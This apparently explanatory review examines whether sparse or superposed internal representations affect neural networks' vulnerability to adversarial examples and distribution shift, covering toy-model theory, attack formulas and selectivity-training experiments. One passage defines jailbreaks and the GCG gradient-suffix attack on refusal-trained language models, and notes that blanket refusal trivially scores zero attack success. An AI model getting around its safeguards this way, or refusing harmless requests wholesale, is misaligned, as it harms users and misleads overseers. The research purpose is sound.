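# Whether sparse or distributed internal representations make neural networks more robust to attacks and distribution shift

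## What sparse and distributed codes are, and how robustness is measured

A neural network processes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, in layers of simple computing elements called units or neurons. For each input, every unit produces a number called its activation, and the activations of a whole layer together form that layer's representation of the input. The units get their meanings from training, without anyone assigning them, and the results can be very different. One network may end up with a unit that activates only for dogs, which is the simplest example of a sparse code. Another may use a distributed code, in which "dog" is a pattern over a hundred units that each also take part in the patterns for cars, grass and handwriting.

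Neuroscientists have long discussed the same two kinds of code. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, recall that the "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother, started as a joke. The experiments behind the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" found that the cell also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

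Either sparse or distributed codes could plausibly be more robust to inputs that are hostile, damaged or unlike the training data. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) explains the case for each when images are damaged. Concentrating information in a few units might leave a disturbance fewer places to act, while a change to any one unit might matter less if the information is spread over many. The question also bears on AI safety, because a network with one unit per concept is far easier to inspect, and some researchers now train models with that aim. Developers would want to know whether such models are easier or harder to attack before relying on them.

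### Features, superposition and interference

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a floppy ear in an image or the fact that a text is in French. In the usual model, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues lay it out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), each feature is a direction in activation space, the space that has one axis per unit. A dog unit is the special case in which the direction for "dog" runs along a single axis. When several features are present, the layer's activation vector x is their sum:

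x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. A later layer can read feature i by taking the dot product of x with wᵢ. If all the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the dot product equals fᵢ exactly. But a layer of m units can have at most m such directions, and many more features may be useful to the network.

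Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions, so that feature directions overlap. The reading for feature i then becomes

wᵢ·x = fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ, summed over all j other than i.

The sum is interference, the false signal that other active features add to the reading because their directions overlap with wᵢ. Interference may make crowded codes easier to attack, since an adversary might make many small false signals add up.

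Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate superposition by representing red, green and blue as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each pair of directions has a dot product of −½, so pure red gives a reading of 1 for red and −½ for both green and blue. A ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings, so three features fit in two dimensions. But when all three primaries are present, different mixtures can land on the same point. A dark red with red, green and blue values of (1/3, 0, 0) shares a point with a salmon with values (1, 2/3, 2/3), and no later layer can separate them. If at most two of the three primaries ever occur together, each point represents only one mixture.

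A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one understandable feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Superposition makes polysemantic units unavoidable, but a network can have polysemantic units without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a simple example. If two features have a unit each and the code is rotated by 45 degrees, both units respond to both features, but the features' directions are still at right angles and the code has lost no information. The survey therefore adopts a definition of superposition based on directions rather than units, which requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can still recover every feature to a stated accuracy.

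In a trained network nobody knows the feature directions in advance. A common tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small additional network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use a plain version. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a code z that has more entries than the layer has units:

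z = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

A decoder then rebuilds the activations from dictionary directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

x′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training minimises the loss

‖x − x′‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The λ term penalises activity in z, so most entries stay at zero for any one input, and the dictionary directions that remain in use are candidate features. Because the training objective produces this sparsity, z can be sparse even when every unit of the original network is active on every input.

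### Six properties that go by the name of sparsity

Researchers use "sparse" for at least six properties of a network, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

Units can be selective, meaning that each responds to few kinds of input. For image classifiers, Leavitt and Morcos measure this with the class selectivity index:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation on all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. Scores range from 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes to 1 for a unit that responds to only one. The index is a rough guide to what a unit encodes, since a unit with a little information about many classes also gets a low score.

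How many units are active on a single input is a separate matter. Zennaro and Chen (2016), in *Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering*, distinguish this population sparsity from lifetime sparsity, which concerns how selectively one unit responds across many inputs. Because activations are rarely exactly zero, researchers often measure concentration instead of counting. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, use Top-k energy, the share of the total squared activation that sits in the largest k percent of entries:

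Top-k energy = (sum of hᵢ² over the largest k% of entries) / (sum of hᵢ² over all entries)

For k = 10, a vector with entries of equal size scores 0.1, and a vector with everything in one entry scores 1. The score depends on the input as well as the network. Jin and colleagues found that the same language model produces more concentrated final-layer activations on harder tasks.

A code can also be called sparse if it has little superposition. In a toy network whose feature directions are known, Elhage and colleagues count features per dimension as ‖W‖²/m. The columns of W are the feature directions, ‖W‖² is the sum of its squared entries, and m is the number of dimensions. Each feature adds about 1 to ‖W‖² if the network represents it and about 0 if the network ignores it.

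For real networks Bereska and colleagues start from an SAE. They take each dictionary feature's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs, compute the entropy H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and define the number of effective features as

F = exp(H(p))

Dividing F by the number of units N gives ψ = F/N, and a ψ above 1 indicates superposition. Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one takes 97% and the others 1% each, F drops to about 1.2. In toy networks, the measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values taken directly from the weights. However, when the SAE's penalty λ was too weak, F kept growing as the dictionary grew, so F is safer for comparing networks under identical settings than as an absolute number.

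Low effective dimension means that a representation varies along few directions, however many units the layer has. Principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variance in order, and Leavitt and Morcos count how many are needed to explain 95% of the variance. This count cannot exceed the number of units, although a layer can represent more features than it has units through superposition.

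The two remaining properties concern how the network computes its activations. The first is weight sparsity. A network has sparse weights if most of the connection strengths between its units are zero. The second is whether a function, such as a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests, depends on a few components or many. Researchers test this by ablation, which means disabling components and checking whether the network still performs the function. A function spread across many components can still be fragile, because it may need all of them at once. It survives the loss of one only if the code is redundant, meaning that several components can each perform the function alone.

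Four units are enough to show that a code can have one of these properties without another. Suppose that each input shows one thing and that all classes are equally common. In the "own unit" code, dog, cat, car and tree each have their own unit. The "rotated" code represents the same four classes after a rotation that makes every unit respond to all of them with equal strength, positively or negatively. The "pairs" code has six classes, each represented by a different pair of the four units. In the "copies" code, all four units fire for dogs and are silent otherwise.

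| Code | Selectivity index of each unit | Units active on a dog | Features per dimension | Components for 95% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Rotated | 0 (ignoring signs) | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Pairs | 0.43 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Copies | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

Each unit in the "copies" code is perfectly selective, yet every unit is active on a dog. The rotated code's units look mixed when inspected individually, but the code has no superposition. Silencing one unit removes "dog" from the "own unit" code but leaves three working detectors in the "copies" code. The codes do not determine the weights, so the table omits them. A dog unit may take input from four units in the layer below or from four thousand.

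Real systems show similar splits. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* reports that only a small fraction of neurons in rats responded vigorously to any given tone, even though the neurons were broadly tuned. Half of the neurons responded to none of the simple sounds tested. In artificial networks, dropout (switching off random units during training) is known to make units more polysemantic, since features need copies on several units to survive. Even so, Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced measured superposition, cutting the number of effective features by up to half. They suggest that the copies take up room that other features would have used.

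"Distributed" is also imprecise, because people use it for two different kinds of code. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) illustrates both with codes for coloured shapes that Simon Thorpe devised in 1989. In the first, which Olah calls composition, each colour and each shape has its own unit, so a green square activates two units. In the second, four units number sixteen colour-shape combinations in binary, which is superposition at its densest. A reader can understand the compositional code one unit at a time, but in the binary code most colours and shapes have no simple readout. Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same space, so a network that uses more of one tends to use less of the other.

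### Why rare features lead to crowded codes

Sparsity can also be a property of the data, and this usage causes the most confusion. Elhage and colleagues call a feature sparse if it is absent from most inputs. This kind of sparsity encourages superposition.

Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest case, in which two features must share one unit. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. If the unit represents only one feature, it makes an error whenever the other is present, so the expected error is p. If it instead stores one feature as +1 and the other as −1, the reading is correct unless both are present, when they cancel and the network misses both. This happens with probability p², so the expected error is 2p². Sharing is therefore better when p is below one half. For features that appear in 1% of inputs, it reduces the expected error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

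The "pairs" code above also works only as long as pictures with two of the objects are rare. If dog uses units 1 and 2 and car uses units 3 and 4, a picture with both activates all four units. A picture with a cat (units 1 and 3) and a tree (units 2 and 4) activates the same four, so the code can't distinguish the two pictures.

Networks learn these solutions in training. Elhage and colleagues gave a small network five features of differing importance and two dimensions to store them in. When all the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports toy-model experiments in which no superposition appeared at any of seven levels of sparsity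 when there were as many dimensions as features. With twice as many features as dimensions, 74% of the features were in superposition once each was absent from 30% of inputs. Sharing dimensions helps a network that has too few for its features, and it causes less interference when those features are rarely present.

Penalising activity in the hidden layer has the opposite effect. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, such a penalty removed superposition but raised the loss. So "sparse features" in one paper and "sparse activations" in another can refer to conditions that have opposite effects on superposition.

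### How researchers test robustness

Adversarial robustness is accuracy in the worst case. The tester sets a limit on how much the input can change, such as a maximum shift per pixel, and looks for the change within that limit that most harms the network's performance. Two standard attacks on image classifiers are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts all pixels in one step in the direction that increases the network's error, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats smaller steps while staying within the limit. PGD is usually the stronger test. Both attacks use the network's gradients to choose each step, so a network can look robust because its gradients lead the attack in the wrong direction, even though harmful changes exist within the limit. This is called gradient masking.

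Corruption robustness is average accuracy on inputs degraded by noise, blur, weather and similar effects that are not chosen to fool the model. Leavitt and Morcos measure it on the Tiny ImageNet-C benchmark, averaging over 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Corruption is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Other forms use undamaged inputs, such as the unmodified photographs in ImageNet-A, which were selected because classifiers get them wrong. For language models, the shift may be a harder problem, a longer text, or a document that contradicts what the model learned in training.

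Jailbreak tests apply to language models trained to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. Many jailbreaks are ordinary text, such as a role-play scenario. The standard automated attack is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses the model's gradients to find a string of tokens, often gibberish, to append to the request.

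A better score on one of these tests is only weak evidence of a better score on the others, partly because of geometry. If a classifier scores a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, by a weighted sum, a change in the most harmful direction moves the score about 55 times as far as a typical random change of the same length. This is because a random direction in n dimensions has a component of only about 1/√n along any given line. A network can therefore cope well with noise and still fail under attack. Conversely, training against tiny worst-case changes may do little against fog, which alters an image far more and in directions the attack never used.

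Some training methods improve robustness to both image corruption and adversarial attacks, but Leavitt and Morcos found that networks with less selective units did better on corrupted images and worse under FGSM and PGD attacks. Accuracy on ImageNet-A hardly changed with selectivity. Conclusions about how selectivity affects robustness therefore depend on which test is used.

Jailbreaks differ even more from adversarial images, because an attacker who writes prompts isn't limited to small changes and can replace all the text around a request. An adversarial image makes a classifier misread its input, whereas a jailbroken model may represent the request accurately and still answer it. More reliable features would not necessarily prevent this, since the weak point may be the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate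 of zero, so a low rate is weak evidence of robustness unless the model is also tested on harmless requests.

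## Theory and toy networks on how overlapping features can be attacked

Interference between features is usually small, but an attacker who can line up the false signals it creates may be able to greatly change a layer's reading of one feature while barely changing the feature itself. Researchers have used this idea to explain adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that cause errors), and have tested the explanation mainly in toy networks, where they can read the feature directions straight from the weights.

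### From interference to an attack

As the previous section showed, if every direction has length 1, the reading of feature j is its own strength plus the strength of every other feature multiplied by that feature's overlap with wⱼ:

wⱼ·x = fⱼ + Σ fᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ), summed over all i other than j.

On ordinary inputs most features are absent, so most terms in the sum are zero. Shi and colleagues show that if at most k features are active, none of them stronger than 1, and no two directions overlap by more than μ, the interference is at most kμ. It will usually be smaller, because false signals from positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. The network can then filter out much of what remains with a negative bias before a ReLU, which turns small readings into zero but also slightly weakens the true ones.

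Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that this filter works only while the total interference stays below the bias. An attacker need not respect the statistics of ordinary inputs. If the attacker changes the strength of each feature i by δᵢ, the reading changes by

δⱼ + Σ δᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ).

An attacker can make every term in the sum positive by raising the features whose overlap with wⱼ is positive and lowering those whose overlap is negative. The resulting input contains a small amount of almost every feature, which would rarely happen naturally. In a deep network, the false readings become inputs to the next layer. Gorton and Lewis argue that an attacker could exploit the overlaps there too, so that errors build up from layer to layer.

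### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not experimental results. Suppose a network represents 102 features as directions in 51 dimensions, and every pair of directions overlaps by 1/√101 (about 0.1), with some overlaps positive and others negative. By the Welch bound, no arrangement of 102 directions in 51 dimensions can make all the overlaps smaller. Mathematicians can construct this arrangement from a "conference matrix".

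If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, an ordinary input contains on average about one of the other 101 features, and each adds a false signal of at most 0.1 to the target's reading. A false signal of about 0.5 would take at least five other features at full strength, all contributing with the same sign, and fewer than one input in 200 contains that many.

If every feature changes by 0.05 with random signs, the target's reading moves by about 0.07 (one standard deviation), since √(0.05² + 101 × 0.05²/101) = 0.05 × √2. If an attacker chooses the signs, the reading moves by 0.05 + 101 × 0.05/√101, or about 0.55. With 102 dimensions and no overlap, it would move by 0.05 either way. The table adds a limit on the overall length of the change and a different way of packing the features.

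| How the features change | 102 dimensions, no overlap | 51 dimensions, equal overlaps | 51 dimensions, opposite pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each by 0.05, random signs | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Each by up to 0.05, chosen by an attacker | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Overall length 0.5, chosen by an attacker | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

When the change to each feature is limited separately and all the overlaps are equal, an attacker can move the reading eleven times as far as if the features didn't overlap. Random changes of the same size move it only 1.4 times as far.

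A Euclidean limit, which restricts the overall length of the change, reduces the attacker's gain from overlap to √2. Even without overlap, the attacker can now put the whole allowed change into the target feature, so changing the others as well adds much less. More generally, if directions of equal length are spread evenly through the space, the gain under a Euclidean limit is the square root of the number of features per dimension, or about 2.2 for five features per dimension.

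How much superposition helps an attacker therefore depends on the attack budget. Attacks on images usually limit the change in pixels rather than in features, and it is hard to convert one limit into the other. If each feature depended on its own group of pixels, a limit per pixel would act much like a limit per feature. But when features share pixels, raising one feature may prevent the attacker from raising another.

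The last column shows the same 102 features packed into the same 51 dimensions as opposite pairs, with each pair at right angles to all the others. Every feature overlaps completely with its partner and not at all with the rest, so an attacker who can change each feature only by a limited amount can at most double the effect. But partners cancel if both are present. The other packing has the same total squared overlap, yet it is more than five times as easy to attack under the same limit per feature.

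### The best attack on a simple classifier

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, apply the same reasoning to a classifier with a narrow middle layer. A matrix E turns the input u into an activation vector x = Eu with few dimensions, and the score for class c is w_c·x. An attacker wants to turn class a into class b by adding a change δ of length at most ε to the input. This changes the gap between the scores of b and a by

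(w_b − w_a)·Eδ = δ·Eᵀ(w_b − w_a).

For a δ of fixed length, the dot product is largest when δ points in the same direction as the other vector, so the best attack is proportional to Eᵀ(w_b − w_a). This is the paper's first proposition.

In the trained toy networks, evidence for a class enters the middle layer along nearly the same direction that the network later uses to score that class. The best attack for changing the prediction from class a to class b therefore changes the evidence for each class c in proportion to w_c·(w_b − w_a), where w_c is the direction for class c. If the class directions are at right angles, this is zero for every class except a and b, so the attacker can only add real evidence for b and remove real evidence for a. If the directions overlap, the attack also changes the evidence for unrelated classes, so it can look arbitrary to a person.

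Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in a plane. Class 1 lies along (1, 0) and class 2 along (0, 1). If class 3 lies along (1, 1)/√2, it overlaps equally with both, and the best attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 lies along (1, −1)/√2 instead, the same attack lowers the evidence for class 3 by √2 for every unit it raises the evidence for class 2, so class 3 changes more than either of the classes the attack is meant to affect. Both networks represent three classes in two dimensions, so the amount of compression alone doesn't determine the attack's effects.

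Their second proposition concerns two networks that differ only by a rotation Q of the middle layer, so that E′ = QE and w′_c = Qw_c. The best attack on the second network is proportional to

E′ᵀ(w′_b − w′_a) = EᵀQᵀQ(w_b − w_a) = Eᵀ(w_b − w_a),

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. Both networks therefore have the same best attack. This suggests a reason why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another: the networks may have arranged their features in the same way, even if individual units look different.

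The rotation result implies that in a linear middle layer, the best attack would be the same for the sparse "own unit" code and the distributed "rotated" code described earlier. Overlap between the feature directions matters there, regardless of how selective the units are.

As Shi and colleagues note, the attack formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability. The formula holds for any linear classifier of this form, whether or not its features overlap. Testing whether superposition is the cause requires experiments that vary the overlap.

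### Does vulnerability grow with superposition?

Elhage and colleagues ran the first such experiment, on toy networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Without superposition, the combined weights from the inputs to the first output are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition they look more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), and each ε lets an attacker influence the first output through an unrelated input.

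The researchers limited the size of each attack to 10% of the average length of an input vector. Gradient-based attacks worked poorly on very sparse features because the ReLUs were at zero 99% of the time and left no gradient to follow, a problem called gradient masking. The researchers instead calculated the best attack on each output from the weights and used the most harmful one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

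The result roughly agrees with the arithmetic above. When feature directions are evenly spread, an attack of limited Euclidean size can move a reading further than it could without overlap, by a factor of the square root of the number of features per dimension. These networks' loss is a squared error, so it should rise roughly in proportion to the number of features per dimension. More training data would not help, since superposition is the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data.

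Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features and 20 hidden units, varying how often each feature was present. Using the attack of Elhage and colleagues, they found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability. This correlation does not isolate the effect of superposition, because anything else that changes steadily with feature frequency would also correlate with vulnerability. In particular, the networks with the most superposition were also tested on the sparsest inputs.

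Gorton and Lewis acknowledge this problem but expect it to work against their result, because when fewer features are active, fewer ReLUs are open and a small change has fewer paths to the output. They also point to networks they trained on attacked inputs, which had less superposition and were less vulnerable at the same feature frequency. This evidence is helpful, but such training aims directly at robustness and may improve it in other ways.

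Most of Gorton and Lewis's results come from a different attack, which adds a little noise to avoid the masking problem and then takes a single gradient step. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a clear dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip, and neither does the worked example. Opposite pairs are much harder to attack in that example under a limit per feature, but the experiment used a Euclidean limit, under which pairs offer no advantage in a linear reading. The dip may have something to do with the ReLU, or the one-step attack may have missed harmful changes. A dip of that size is unlikely under the calculated attack, where the correlation was 0.99.

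Stevinson and colleagues varied the number of classes and dimensions instead of the frequency of features. Each input lists several pieces of evidence for every class, many of them zero, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network has to pass this evidence through a narrow middle layer and pick the class. Under attacks limited to a size of 0.2, robust accuracy fell steeply as more classes shared each dimension:

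| Width of the middle layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Crowding seems to matter more than the number of classes, at least in networks this small. With ten classes in five dimensions, the network kept a robust accuracy of 87.2%, while with eight classes in two dimensions it kept only 11.1%.

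### Do attacks follow the overlaps?

A rise in vulnerability could have many causes. To check whether attacks exploit interference, Stevinson and colleagues compared the input changes found by PGD, the standard step-by-step gradient attack, with the best attack according to their formula. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored 0.00.

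Some agreement was inevitable, since PGD follows the gradient and the gradient of a linear network is easy to calculate. The comparison is more informative for networks the proof doesn't cover. With a ReLU after the final layer, the similarity stayed at 0.96 and 0.92 for the two larger sizes. For SPSA, an attack that has no access to gradients and estimates them by trying small changes, the similarity was 0.86 and 0.79.

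The researchers also tested the prediction that networks share adversarial examples to the extent that they arrange their features alike. They used the training data to control how similar the arrangements were. When the evidence for different classes was independent, networks with different random starting weights learned different arrangements. When classes came in pairs that tended to be active together, this fixed part of the arrangement. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together, nearly all the networks learned the same arrangement.

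Attacks made on one network fooled another 5% of the time with independent classes, 33% with pairs and 98% with the ring. The similarity of the arrangements also rose, from 0.18 to 0.47 to 0.92, in networks with six classes and two dimensions. Real images contain many correlations, which could partly explain why attacks transfer between image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues also report related patterns in vision transformers, a common type of image classifier.

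### What happens when superposition goes away?

When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues learned directions at right angles. In 1,000 attempts, no attack succeeded at any of the sizes tested. The correct class is a simple sum, so the researchers could recalculate it after every attack. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct answer did not. A network that has learned the rule exactly cannot fail this test. The result therefore shows that the networks could learn the rule once they had enough dimensions, and that crowding had caused the errors that attackers exploited. The robust accuracies of 98.7% and 92.0% for one class per dimension may be below 100% because they also count ordinary mistakes and attacks that changed the correct class.

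The researchers also kept one class direction at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change the evidence for that class, as the formula predicts.

Neither experiment offers a practical defence. As Shi and colleagues observe, the first changes the width of the layer relative to the number of classes. It doesn't solve the problem for a network with more features than dimensions, because that many directions can't all be at right angles to one another.

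Adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) can reduce superposition without adding dimensions. When Elhage and colleagues briefly tried it in their toy networks, superposition fell, but eliminating it took attacks as large as 80% of the input vector's length, a size they considered unreasonable.

Gorton and Lewis adversarially trained networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs for 150,000 steps, with attacks of 10% of the input's length. Networks with ordinary training had about twice as much interference between features, on average, as the adversarially trained ones. Attacked inputs activated many interfering features in the ordinary networks but only a few in the adversarially trained ones, much as clean inputs did. Gorton and Lewis's intuition is that ordinary training lowers the average interference, whereas adversarial training lowers the worst case. They report signs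 of the same change in ResNet18, an image classifier.

The adversarially trained toy networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some patterns of overlap are more vulnerable than others, even when the total amount of overlap is the same. The worked example supports this conjecture for attacks that limit the change to each feature. Features per dimension is a convenient summary of superposition, but two networks with the same value could differ widely in robustness.

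These experiments make a good case that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues claim only this, and say they have not shown that superposition is necessary. An attacker will use whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input. The researchers suggest that this weakness may be superposition in networks that are short of capacity, and something else in others.

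### Feature purification

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) had earlier described a weakness that can arise even when features don't overlap. In their model, each input is a sum of features plus noise. The n features are at right angles to each other in n dimensions, and each input contains only about k of them. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the features. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units learns the task by gradient descent.

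They prove that ordinary training gives the network nearly perfect accuracy on clean inputs and almost none under small attacks. Unlimited data and very long training don't change this. Ideally, each hidden unit would detect a single feature. In fact, leaving out constants, the weights of a typical successful unit have the form

v ≈ dⱼ + (k/n) Σ ±dᵢ, summed over all i other than j,

where d₁, d₂, … are the feature directions. The unit has one large, pure component and a trace of every other feature. Allen-Zhu and Li call this trace a dense mixture.

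Gradient descent creates the mixture. Each step moves a unit's weights slightly towards whatever correlates with the label, and the weighted sum of all the features correlates with the label by definition. An ordinary input contains few features and barely activates the mixture, so ordinary training does not push the network to remove it.

Suppose there are 10,000 features and 25 are present at a time. Ignoring constants again, an ordinary input of length 1 adds about 0.0025 to a unit's reading through the mixture. A change of the same length along the mixture adds about 0.25, a hundred times as much, so even a much shorter change can matter. All the units contain the same mixture, so the effects add up. Independently trained networks contain it too, which is another explanation for why attacks transfer.

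Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial training removes most of the mixture with only a small change to the weights. They also prove that the network then withstands any attack up to a certain size, even if training used only a simple one-step attack. They found a similar pattern in ResNet-34 image classifiers on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, the networks were over 80% accurate on clean images and 0% accurate under attack. With adversarial training, they were over 65% accurate on clean images and over 42% accurate under attack, although the weights of most units pointed in nearly the same direction as before.

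Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, reached a similar conclusion without relying on the behaviour of gradient descent. In the class of two-layer networks they studied, many solutions come close to the lowest possible loss on clean data, but only those in which nearly every unit has a single feature also come close to the lowest loss under attack. When each unit has one feature, an attacker can work only through the features present in the input, but mixing features within units lets the attacker use absent ones too. In the illustration with 25 of 10,000 features present, all equally important, mixing could make an attack up to 20 times as effective.

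Xing and colleagues extended the result to contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell whether two inputs are views of the same thing. They also found that a network with purified units can remain robust on a new task, even if training on that task uses only clean data.

This theory does favour sparse codes, meaning codes whose units each respond to one feature. Rotating a code makes no difference to the best attack on a linear layer, but a ReLU unit with a threshold can block a small disturbance as long as the feature it detects is absent. If the unit also responds to other features, any of them can push it over the threshold and let the disturbance through. So the selectivity of units can matter for robustness even when no feature directions overlap. Real networks have both thresholds and superposition, and neither theory predicts which has the greater effect.

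### Rival explanations

Other explanations of adversarial examples don't depend on how a network arranges its features. In the best-known early one, Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Tiny changes to each of an input's thousands of values can add up to a large change in a weighted sum. Stevinson and colleagues regard their account as a refinement of this idea, in which linearity makes the attack possible and the overlaps between features determine which directions are sensitive.

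A second group of explanations relies on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. On a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point lies close to any region that covers a reasonable share of the surface. If a classifier errs on even a small share of inputs, most other inputs will therefore be close to an error. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) traces this approach to work by Gilmer and colleagues on data arranged in concentric spheres. Later proofs showed that any imperfect classifier must have adversarial examples if the data is spread out enough. Another result shows that they are avoidable if each class occupies a small enough region, so whether the argument applies to real data depends on how that data is distributed.

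Untrained networks provide the clearest evidence that adversarial examples don't require learned superposition. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reviews proofs that networks with random weights have adversarial examples. For an input with n values, the required change is about 1/√n of the input's norm, ignoring logarithmic factors, or roughly 2% for a CIFAR-10 image. The first proof applied only to networks in which each layer is narrower than the one before, which forces directions to overlap. Later proofs removed this restriction.

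Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks learn "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. They altered images so that a network assigned them to the wrong class, labelled them with that wrong class, and trained a new network on them. The new network classified clean images correctly, so the alterations must have contained useful information. Gorton and Lewis think superposition could also explain this result, if an attack consists of interfering combinations of useful features. Stevinson and colleagues argue that whether a feature is robust depends on how its direction overlaps with those that decide the class.

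*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) says there is still no consensus on why adversarial examples exist. It proposes that they arise because the set of inputs that a network treats as examples of a concept has high dimensionality. It also discusses the theory that networks fail only on inputs unlike any natural data, and notes that researchers have since found adversarial examples among natural-looking inputs.

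Several of these causes could operate in the same network. To measure how much superposition contributes, researchers would need to change the overlap between features while keeping the data, task and network size the same. Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this outside toy networks.

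## Training experiments that make units more or less selective

Researchers can train the units in a real image classifier to respond to fewer or more classes and then test the network's robustness. Leavitt and Morcos ran the most direct experiments of this kind. Before testing robustness, they found in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) that making units more selective lowered accuracy on clean images, while making them less selective did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it.

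### What removing units could and could not reveal

Earlier work on selectivity relied mostly on ablation. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) adapted the class selectivity index from neuroscience and silenced units one at a time to see whether the selective ones mattered most. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In larger networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing a highly selective unit tended to do less damage than removing an unselective one.

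Removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes while barely changing overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. In general, the more selective a unit was, the more its removal hurt the worst-affected class. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units were important for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

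Ablation has two limits as a test of whether selectivity is useful. Removing a selective unit does no harm if other units duplicate it, as in the "copies" code described earlier. Ablation also damages a network that learned to rely on the removed unit, so it can't show how well the network would have done if it had never learned selective units.

### Adding selectivity to the loss

To avoid these problems, Leavitt and Morcos changed what the network learns. They trained classifiers to minimise

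loss = cross-entropy − α μ_SI

Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is low when the network assigns a high probability to the correct class. μ_SI is the network's mean selectivity index, averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that layers with many units don't dominate. It excludes the output layer, whose units have to be selective for the network to classify anything.

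A negative α discourages selectivity, a positive α encourages it, and an α of zero leaves training unchanged. If mean selectivity is 0.35, for example, an α of −2 adds 0.7 to the loss, which training can reduce by making the units less selective. An α of +2 subtracts 0.7, and training can lower the loss further by making the units more selective.

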